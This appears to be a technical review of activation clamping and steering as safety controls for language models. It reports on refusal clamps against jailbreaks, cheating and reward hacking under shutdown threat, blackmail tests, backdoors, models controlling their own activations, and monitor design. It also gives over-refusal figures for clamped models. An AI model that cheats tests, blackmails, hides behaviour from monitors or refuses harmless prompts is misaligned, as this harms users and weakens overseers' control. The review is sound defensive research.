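| Measure | Unmodified | System prompt | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
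| Harmful prompts refused, Wild Guard | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused, Wild Guard | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| Successful Crescendo attacks | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
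| GSM8K, mathematics | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The clamp made the model much safer on Wild Guard, but it also made the model refuse many more harmless prompts. If 1 prompt in 100 were harmful and the Wild Guard rates applied, the clamp at 10 would stop about 32 more harmful prompts out of 10,000 and wrongly refuse about 3,400 more harmless ones. The number of wrong refusals would probably be lower in practice, because ordinary prompts look less suspicious than Wild Guard's.

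Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increased refusals of harmful Wild Guard prompts by only 5 percentage points, but lowered GSM8K accuracy by another 34 points. A system prompt telling the model to consider safety led to fewer refusals of harmful Wild Guard prompts than clamping did, and more needless refusals on XSTest. However, it stopped slightly more Crescendo attacks than even the clamp at 12, and it barely lowered benchmark scores.

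O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so needless refusal does not explain the lower scores. Accuracy fell across all the main subject areas of MMLU, including topics with no obvious connection to safety. They also found that clamping a feature for Western philosophy could lower accuracy even more than clamping the refusal feature did. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The losses therefore seem to come from this way of clamping features rather than from a conflict between safety and ability.

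Response quality fell much less with milder clamping. O'Brien and colleagues clamped two refusal features together and tested this on harmful prompts ending in a string of text optimised to make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure".

| Both features clamped to | Successful attacks | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clamp | 53.8% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| 4 | 13.0% | 65.8% | 84.5% |
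| 6 | 3.3% | 61.7% | 81.7% |
| 12 | Not reported | 26.0% | 8.3% |

At a setting of 4, the clamp stopped most of these attacks and lowered MMLU accuracy by 3 points. The researchers had optimised the attack strings against the unclamped model, so this is a favourable test for the clamp. At 12, MMLU accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

A smaller experiment on Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar trade-off. Clamping a refusal feature to 2.5 raised refusals of harmful Wild Guard prompts from 59.8% to 80.0%, while the MMLU score fell from 68.0% to 59.1% and the GSM8K score from 78.9% to 60.7%.

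According to O'Brien and colleagues, Anthropic's 2024 study of feature steering and social bias also found that steering could bring out the intended behaviour but could harm general performance. They also cite its finding that a description of the text where a feature is active doesn't always predict what steering with that feature will do. An operator therefore can't rely on a feature's label to estimate the side effects of clamping it.

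### A narrow useful range

An open attempt to reproduce Golden Gate Claude used an Eiffel Tower feature at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. Steering by addition had little effect at low strengths. At a strength of about half the typical activation length of 15, the model began to mention the tower, but its fluency and ability to follow instructions dropped abruptly. At higher strengths, the output became repetitive gibberish that no longer mentioned the tower.

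The useful strength also depended on the prompt, so a single constant is too strong for some prompts and too weak for others. When asked who it was, the model claimed to be a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it clearly mentioned the tower at 11 but not at 8.

At the best steering strength found for all prompts, an LLM judge gave the steered answers an average of 1.03 out of 2 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. An unsteered model with a system prompt telling it to mention the tower scored 1.55 for fluency and also scored higher on the other two measures.

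Replacing addition with a clamp at the same strength produced more mentions of the tower without lowering the other scores. This may be because the clamp counteracts parts of the model that would otherwise suppress the topic, but the experiment didn't test this. An earlier benchmark on Gemma models favoured addition over clamping, so neither method has a general advantage.

The feature's maximum observed activity was 4.77, so ten times that would be about 48. In the earlier example, a push of that size left the rest of the activation at 30% of its former size. Strengths above 20 almost always produced gibberish in this model, and it is unclear why Claude 3 Sonnet tolerated much larger multiples of the maximum. A multiple of the maximum activity is evidently a poor guide to a safe strength in a new model. Comparing the push with the typical activation length is a better starting point.

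### A clamp that limits the steering itself

A clamp can also protect text from the effects of another intervention. After adding their steering vector, Eshraghi and colleagues rescaled the activation to its original length and clamped its projection onto the steering direction to between 0 and 40. The upper limit is meant to stop the steering from pushing the projection too far. For example, ignoring the rescaling, steering that adds 35 to the projection would raise two tokens from 3 and 12 to 38 and 47, and the clamp would then leave the 38 unchanged and lower the 47 to 40.

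They also applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely to reappear. On some of the Gemma toxicity prompts, they compared steering with and without all three safeguards. The safeguards lowered perplexity from about 82 to 30 and cut repetition to about a third.

The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from the clamp. The repetition penalty targets one of the two measures, and rescaling limits how much the steering can lengthen the activation. The effect of the clamp also depends on the steering strength. Eshraghi and colleagues used strengths of 30 to 35 on Gemma but only 2 to 2.5 on Llama. On Llama, an upper limit of 40 would rarely matter unless projections were already large.

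The safeguards may also have weakened the steering. The researchers argue against this because the steering was the same in both conditions, but they do not report the toxicity reduction without the safeguards. If they reduced toxicity by subtracting a direction that points towards toxic text, as their method of finding the direction suggests, the subtraction would move a token with a projection of 10 to −25, and the clamp would raise it to its lower limit of 0. The clamped version would then be closer to ablation than to the full subtraction, and part of the gain in fluency would come from gentler steering.

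### Fixed-value clamps and limits that rarely act

The loss in response quality from a fixed-value clamp is weak evidence about the loss from a cap that acts only on extreme values, because the clamp can change activations on far more tokens and by larger amounts. Suppose a feature is active on 1% of tokens and its activation never exceeds 5. Over 1,000 tokens, clamping it to 10 raises the activation by 10 on the 990 inactive tokens and by at least 5 on the other ten. Capping it at 4 lowers the activation on at most ten tokens, by no more than 1 each.

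By contrast, a floor of 4 on the same feature raises its activation by 4 on the 990 inactive tokens, so it is nearly a fixed-value clamp. Strengthening refusal through a rarely active feature has this problem because the clamp must act on almost every token, including those in harmless answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when needed, for example when a separate classifier is uncertain whether a prompt is safe. A floor on a direction such as the Assistant Axis avoids the problem only if ordinary projections already lie mostly above the floor.

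A bound that acts often may still do little harm if it only moves tokens' projections to ordinary values, as the floor on the Assistant Axis probably does. But an ordinary value can still be unusual given the rest of the activation, for instance if a floor gives a passage of ghostly dialogue the projection of an ordinary assistant reply.

A very strict bound changes many tokens' projections and can move them to unusual values. If every token's projection exceeds a cap, the cap sets them all to the threshold, as a fixed-value clamp would. In the natural-language tests by Meek and colleagues, the stricter cap on the retrained vector produced more degenerate answers than the milder one.

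### What multiple-choice tests can miss

A multiple-choice question usually needs only a letter as its answer, so the test is unlikely to reveal damage that builds up gradually over a response. Suppose a clamp gives each token an independent 0.5% chance of starting a loop. It would spoil 0.5% of one-token answers but 78% of 300-token answers. A test that only compares the probabilities of the answer letters would not detect the loops, because the model writes nothing.

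Multiple-choice tests can also exaggerate a loss of knowledge. With the refusal feature clamped, Phi-3 Mini chose C on MMLU much more often than any other letter. Some of its wrong answers may therefore reflect a bias toward C on subjects it could still explain correctly in its own words.

Multiple-choice tests can be more sensitive to clamping than tests with written answers. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped only their second refusal feature, setting it to 12, accuracy fell by 11 points on MMLU, which is multiple choice, and by 6 points on GSM8K, where the model writes out its working. The GSM8K score depends on the final number, so a clumsy or repetitive solution can still count as correct. Neither benchmark measures writing quality. Measuring it requires longer answers and separate scores for fluency, repetition and following the instruction.

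An average over all answers can also hide damage from a clamp that acts in only a few. If a clamp acts in 5% of answers and ruins half of those, a model that would otherwise score 80% drops only to 78%. With 1,000 questions, that drop is within the margin of error. Separately scoring the answers in which the clamp acted, and comparing them with unclamped answers to the same prompts, would make the loss much easier to detect.

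## When a bound does not hold the behaviour

A bound keeps a projection within its limit, but what a developer wants to limit is the behaviour. The argument that limiting the projection also limits the behaviour has four premises:

- Moving an activation along the direction changes the behaviour.
- The model has no other way to produce the behaviour.
- The threshold still fits when the inputs change.
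- Later layers do not restore what the clamp removed.

If any of these premises is false, the model can misbehave even while every projection at the clamped layer is within its limit. This happened in both main capping experiments, where the capped chat models still gave some harmful answers and the capped coding agent still sometimes hacked. We can't tell from these results alone which premise failed. Most studies relevant to individual premises use steering by addition, so their results may apply only partly to clamps.

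### Suppressing a direction that predicts cheating

*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tests several directions in Gemma 2 2B, a small model. The post is unreviewed, and the forum automatically rejected it under its rule against text written by language models.

In the main scenario, the model has failed a coding benchmark seven times and faces shutdown if the eighth attempt fails. It can solve the problem honestly or set a variable that falsely marks the solution as verified. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified 26% of unsteered responses as cheating. Adding a direction for calm and confidence raised the rate to 44%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 4%, with 50 responses in each case.

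Another direction was built from 100 pairs of stories about an agent acting with or without authorisation. Steering along it clearly changed the cheating rate in seven of nine conditions, with 100 responses at each strength. In the most responsive condition, the model cheated in 65% of responses without steering, 20% when steered one way and 72% when steered the other.

The author then trained a linear classifier to predict cheating from activations on the model's responses, and subtracted the classifier's direction from every token's activation at layer 20. The table gives the cheating rate before and after the subtraction. Each cell covers 30 to 50 responses, and two judges labelled the same responses.

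| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario, no other steering | 80% → 70% | 33% → 33% |
| Main scenario, calm and confident steering | 53% → 57% | 57% → 27% |
| Second scenario, calm and confident steering | 20% → 27% | 38% → 40% |

The average change was zero as measured by Sonnet and a 9-percentage-point fall as measured by Opus, nearly all of it from one condition. Suppressing a second classifier's direction had no consistent effect either. The author concludes that a direction can predict cheating without giving any control over it.

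Cohen's kappa for the judges' agreement on cheating was 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the author distrusts differences below about 15 points. The experiment could also have missed a 20-point effect in a single condition. Averaging the three conditions gives a margin of error of roughly 11 to 15 points, so the data are compatible with a modest reduction overall. The labels are also a problem, because Sonnet's cheating rate for the unsteered main scenario is 80% here but 26% in the steering experiment. Something other than steering, such as the prompt or the judge's instructions, evidently changed the measured rate by 54 points.

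The post presents the result as a contrast between adding a direction, which worked, and suppressing one, which did not, but the difference more likely comes from how the author found the directions, or from the layer or strength. Subtracting the same vector from every token is steering by addition with a negative multiple, and steering against the authorisation direction did reduce cheating. The suppression was at least strong enough to change the text, since according to both judges the model more often described the cheat as making use of existing infrastructure.

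In responses where the model cheated, the projection onto the classifier's direction peaked about 55% of the way through, while in honest responses it stayed flat. The author suggests suppressing the direction only around that peak. A cap with a suitable threshold would do roughly that without requiring a prediction of when the peak will come, but none of this work tested one.

### Recognising the scenario instead of the behaviour

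The same post shows how a classifier can score well without detecting the behaviour. The author trained classifiers on activations at the end of the prompt, using 17 combinations of scenario and steering. When every combination was in the training data, the classifiers predicted cheating with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90. When the author held out a whole combination, the AUROC fell to between 0.49 and 0.52, which is no better than guessing.

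Suppose a model cheats in 80% of responses in scenario A and 10% in scenario B, with equally many responses in each. A classifier that detects only the scenario gives every response in A a high score and every response in B a low one. Its AUROC for cheating is still 0.85, because most cheating responses come from A and most honest ones from B. A cap along the classifier's direction would edit both honest and cheating responses in A and leave the cheating responses in B unchanged.

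These classifiers used only the prompt, so the result doesn't prove that the suppressed direction, which came from responses, had the same flaw. But any developer choosing a direction for a bound could run the test with little effort by holding out whole tasks instead of random examples.

### Comparing the edit with a random one

Even when an edit reduces a behaviour, the chosen direction may not be the reason. A large enough push in any direction can disturb a model's reasoning, and the model may then cheat less because it does everything less well. In *Emotion steering moves cheat*, either removing or strengthening an autoencoder feature associated with cheating raised the cheating rate by about 25 points. If the feature controlled cheating, the two edits should have had opposite effects. The author concludes that both disrupted the model's deliberation.

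The standard control is to repeat the experiment with random or unrelated directions. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute did this while trying to suppress a model's awareness of being tested. Vectors from unrelated contrasts, such as the placement of a book, changed the model's rate of blackmail as much as the intended vectors did. The article is an AI-generated summary, so it is a reason to run the control but isn't firm evidence about those vectors.

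For a cap, the control has to match when the edit happens as well as its size. If r is a random direction of length 1 that is perpendicular to v, a suitable control is

h ← h − max(0, h·v − τ) r

A random-direction control uses the projection onto v to decide when to act and how far to move the activation, but moves it along a random direction r that leaves the projection onto v unchanged. Suppose the cap along v cuts hacking from 27% to 10% and the control cuts it to 24%. Then about 3 of the 17 points come from disturbing the activation at all, and the other 14 from moving it along v. If the control also cut hacking to 10%, the experiment would give no evidence that the direction mattered. A developer should average over several random directions, since a single one could overlap with a direction that affects hacking.

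### Other routes to the same behaviour

A direction can be one of several influences on a behaviour. Suppose a model hacks whenever p + q exceeds 8, where p is the projection onto v and q is the projection onto a perpendicular direction. A cap of 4 on p prevents a hack when p = 7 and q = 2, because the sum falls from 9 to 6. When p = 3 and q = 6, the sum is also 9, but p is already below the cap, so the model still hacks. A steering experiment could show convincingly that v affects hacking in this model without revealing that q does too.

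Backdoors may be a real example. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, planted through training data, that changes a model's behaviour when it appears in a prompt. In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that an anti-refusal backdoor seemed unrelated to the model's ordinary anti-refusal direction. They were studying how to detect backdoors, not block them, but the finding suggests that a bound on the ordinary direction could fail to block such a backdoor.

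The model can also weaken the connection between projection and behaviour. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that most models they tested could partly control their activations when instructed to.

### One setting for changing inputs

A threshold or strength that works on one set of prompts may be wrong for another, and the effect of a direction can reverse. In the LessWrong study, steering towards calm and confidence raised cheating from 26% to 44% in the main scenario. The same steering lowered cheating from 46% to 8% in another scenario, where the model could cheat by copying a stored solution.

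Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, tested steering by addition under the conditions a company would face after release. They chose one steering strength for each method using separate calibration questions, then kept it fixed while changing the prompts. The tests used multiple-choice questions about eight behaviours, including refusal and hallucination.

A method had to control behaviour reliably on ordinary prompts, cause little loss on general benchmarks, and keep working under stress. The stress tests included assigning the model a role, rewording the prompt's template, translating the questions, and encoding them in Base64, which turns readable text into strings of letters, digits and symbols.

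Ding and colleagues report results for refusal on eight combinations of model and method. None achieved reliable control, even on ordinary prompts. Four preserved benchmark scores, and one was robust to stress. The table shows the average probability of the desired answer for the four combinations that steer with a difference in means.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, role prompt | Steered, Base64 | Share kept under Base64 |
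|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 66% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 76% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 83% |

The Base64 scores are all close to 0.5, about what random guessing between two options would give. The models may have been unable to read the encoded questions, in which case the drop is only weak evidence about steering. Scores from the unsteered models on the same encoded questions would settle this, but the main comparison doesn't include them.

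The measure of robustness also favours weak steering. Ding and colleagues divide the worst score under stress by the score on ordinary prompts, and for refusal the Base64 score was the worst in every combination. Gemma passed because its score fell only from 0.58 to 0.48, while the smaller Llama failed because its score fell from 0.77 to 0.51, even though it still scored higher than Gemma under stress. The benchmark therefore gives stronger evidence that a single strength rarely satisfies all three standards than that steering breaks down under stress. Role prompts, the more realistic test, left refusal about the same or stronger in all four models.

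A cap, unlike addition, still keeps projections within its limit when a new prompt raises them all. But if the prompt raises them without making the behaviour more likely, the cap starts to edit activations at harmless tokens. Meek and colleagues had to reset thresholds for natural-language tasks, which suggests that this is a practical problem for caps too.

In one case study by Ding and colleagues, steering continued to shift activations in a consistent direction under stress, but the behaviour still failed the test. This result is relevant to any method that controls a projection, including a clamp, which guarantees that the projection stays within its bound but not that the model behaves as intended.

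### Predicting failure from the first few tokens

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, measured how much the best steering strength varies and tested whether failures are predictable. They steered three small models towards 150 concepts, such as using emojis or writing as a caring peer, on 50 prompts. They used two kinds of vector, with 63 strengths in total across the two, and generated 1.4 million responses. An LLM judge labelled each response as steered too weakly, successfully, or so strongly that it no longer answered the prompt coherently.

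Only 11% to 23% of the responses were successful, depending on the model and the kind of vector. These averages cover the full range of strengths, including many that were certain to be too weak or too strong, so a tuned strength would do better. More importantly, the useful range differed greatly between concepts. For some, a small increase in strength took the model from no visible effect to incoherence. The choice of prompt had a smaller effect.

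To predict the outcome, Fan and colleagues let the steered model write a few tokens, then ran the unsteered model on the same text. They compared the two sets of activations at several layers for the first, second, fourth and sixth tokens, and gave the comparisons to a classifier made of decision trees. When the steering vector was a difference in means, the classifier's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes, was about 0.8 on familiar concepts and about 0.72 on 30 new ones. Outcomes were harder to predict for vectors from logistic regression, with scores of 0.65 to 0.69 on new concepts.

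The classifier correctly identified 87% to 93% of the responses with too much steering, but misclassified 20% to 37% of the successful ones as having too little. It was therefore more reliable for stopping a garbled answer early than for confirming that steering had worked. The first two tokens provided over 75% of the information it used.

This timing may not apply to caps. Steering by addition changes the first token as much as any other, while a cap may not act until the behaviour begins. If hacking first appears late in the model's reasoning, as it usually did with the coding agent, the cap would probably not affect the first six tokens.

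### Checking whether a correction survives

The classifier's most informative features were angles, such as the angle between the steering vector and the difference between steered and unsteered activations, measured up to 15 layers after the edit. The length of that difference was less informative. This fits the idea that a correction works only if later layers preserve its direction, although the analysis is correlational and covers only steering by addition.

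A developer can check whether later layers restore what a clamp removes by running the model on the same text with and without the clamp and comparing the projections at a later layer, using that layer's own direction. Suppose a cap at layer 40 lowers a token's projection from 7 to 4. If the projection at layer 50 is 9 without the cap and 6 with it, the reduction has persisted. If it is 9 without the cap and 8.8 with it, later layers have restored nearly all of what the cap removed, and the developer needs to clamp at more layers.

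Both runs have to use the same text, because otherwise the cap could lower later projections just by changing what the model wrote. If the correction persists but the behaviour continues, rebuilding is an unlikely explanation, and the developer should look for another route to the behaviour.

### Bounding several directions at once

The most direct reply to the problem of other routes is to bound more directions. To prevent the clamps from interfering with each other, the operator can replace the original directions with perpendicular unit vectors v₁ to vₖ that span the same subspace. One option is to limit the combined distance. Let p₁ to pₖ be the projections, measured from their ordinary averages, and let R be √(p₁² + … + pₖ²). If R exceeds a limit τ, the smallest correction that satisfies it is

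h ← h − (1 − τ/R)(p₁v₁ + … + pₖvₖ)

For example, if a token has projections of 3 and 4, R is 5. A limit of 2.5 halves both projections, to 1.5 and 2. The formula also halves −3 and −4, so it restricts movement away from the unwanted behaviour as well as towards it. An operator who wants to restrict only one side needs separate caps.

Bounding more directions adds false alarms, as clamping more layers does, and makes overlap with other concepts more likely. *Steering Clear* sets up a toy classification task to study choices like these. It compares adding a fixed vector with adapters that use projections, and varies how densely the features are packed and how many attributes the method must steer.

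A larger subspace covers only the ways of producing the behaviour that appear in the examples used to build it. It should help most when a behaviour has several known varieties, such as different kinds of refusal, and least against a backdoor whose trigger nobody has found.

### Recalibrating for each prompt

If one setting doesn't suit every prompt, the operator could choose one for each prompt. Fan and colleagues used their classifier to rank the possible strengths for each prompt, then tried the most promising ones in order until the judge found a successful response. With up to 20 attempts, this achieved about 98% of the success rate of trying every strength and generated about 11% as many tokens.

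The same approach could select a cap's threshold, but it relies on a judge that can recognise a good response. A company with such a judge could also use it to block bad responses directly. The search would still be useful before release, to find settings for many kinds of input.

Adjusting the threshold automatically during use is risky because the threshold can follow the drift it was meant to stop. Suppose the software sets a cap at the 95th percentile of the projections in the current conversation. A prompt that gradually raises all projections by 5 also raises the cap by 5. Switching between a few thresholds that the operator has tested in advance avoids this, provided the user can't control the switch.

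### Monitoring beside a clamp

A monitor can use a direction that predicts the behaviour even if the direction doesn't cause it. The monitor measures the projection onto that direction and, when the value is suspicious, alerts a person or sends the response to a stricter check. Kowalski and colleagues note that leading AI companies already use classifiers on activations as safeguards.

A monitor on the clamped direction has to measure the projection before the clamp edits it. With a cap of 4, projections of 5 and 15 both become 4, so the difference between them is lost afterwards. How much the clamp corrects is also a useful signal. If a cap that normally edits 1% of tokens suddenly edits 40%, the change is worth investigating, because either the model is moving towards the behaviour or the threshold doesn't suit the text.

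A monitor adds more protection when it misses different harmful responses from the clamp. If each misses 30% of harmful responses independently, 9% get past both. If both use the same direction and miss the same responses, 30% still get through. A monitor that reads the finished text, or uses a direction built from different data, should therefore add more protection than one that reuses the clamp's direction v.

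A monitor's accuracy in tests can also be misleading. Anthropic researchers studied classifiers that detect when a model with a planted backdoor is about to misbehave. They suspect that the signal was easy to find partly because of how they inserted the backdoor, and they leave open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show a similar signal.

### Training that makes the clamp unnecessary

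Chen and colleagues proposed preventative steering in *Persona Vectors* (2025) to stop a model from acquiring an unwanted trait. A persona vector is a difference in means for a character trait, built automatically from a description of the trait in words. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that when this vector is added during fine-tuning, the model itself does not have to shift along that direction to fit the training data.

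Adding the vector for an unwanted trait to a model's activations during training can reduce how much of that trait the model learns. Suppose a model has an average projection of 2 onto a sycophancy direction, and fitting new training examples would raise it to 5. If the developer adds 3v to the activations throughout training, where v is the unit vector in that direction, the average projection is already 5, so training is less likely to change the weights in a way that raises it. When the developer removes the vector after training, the projection returns to about 2. In practice, the model may still learn part of the trait in another way.

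Preventative steering during fine-tuning avoids edits during generation, along with the false alarms and damaged text they can cause. But it applies only to changes that fine-tuning would introduce. Keeping one trait out of the weights doesn't stop the model from playing a character that a jailbreak assigns in the prompt. A developer could use preventative steering and still put a floor on activations along the Assistant Axis afterwards. The developer would need to recheck the floor's direction and threshold, because fine-tuning changes the activations they came from.
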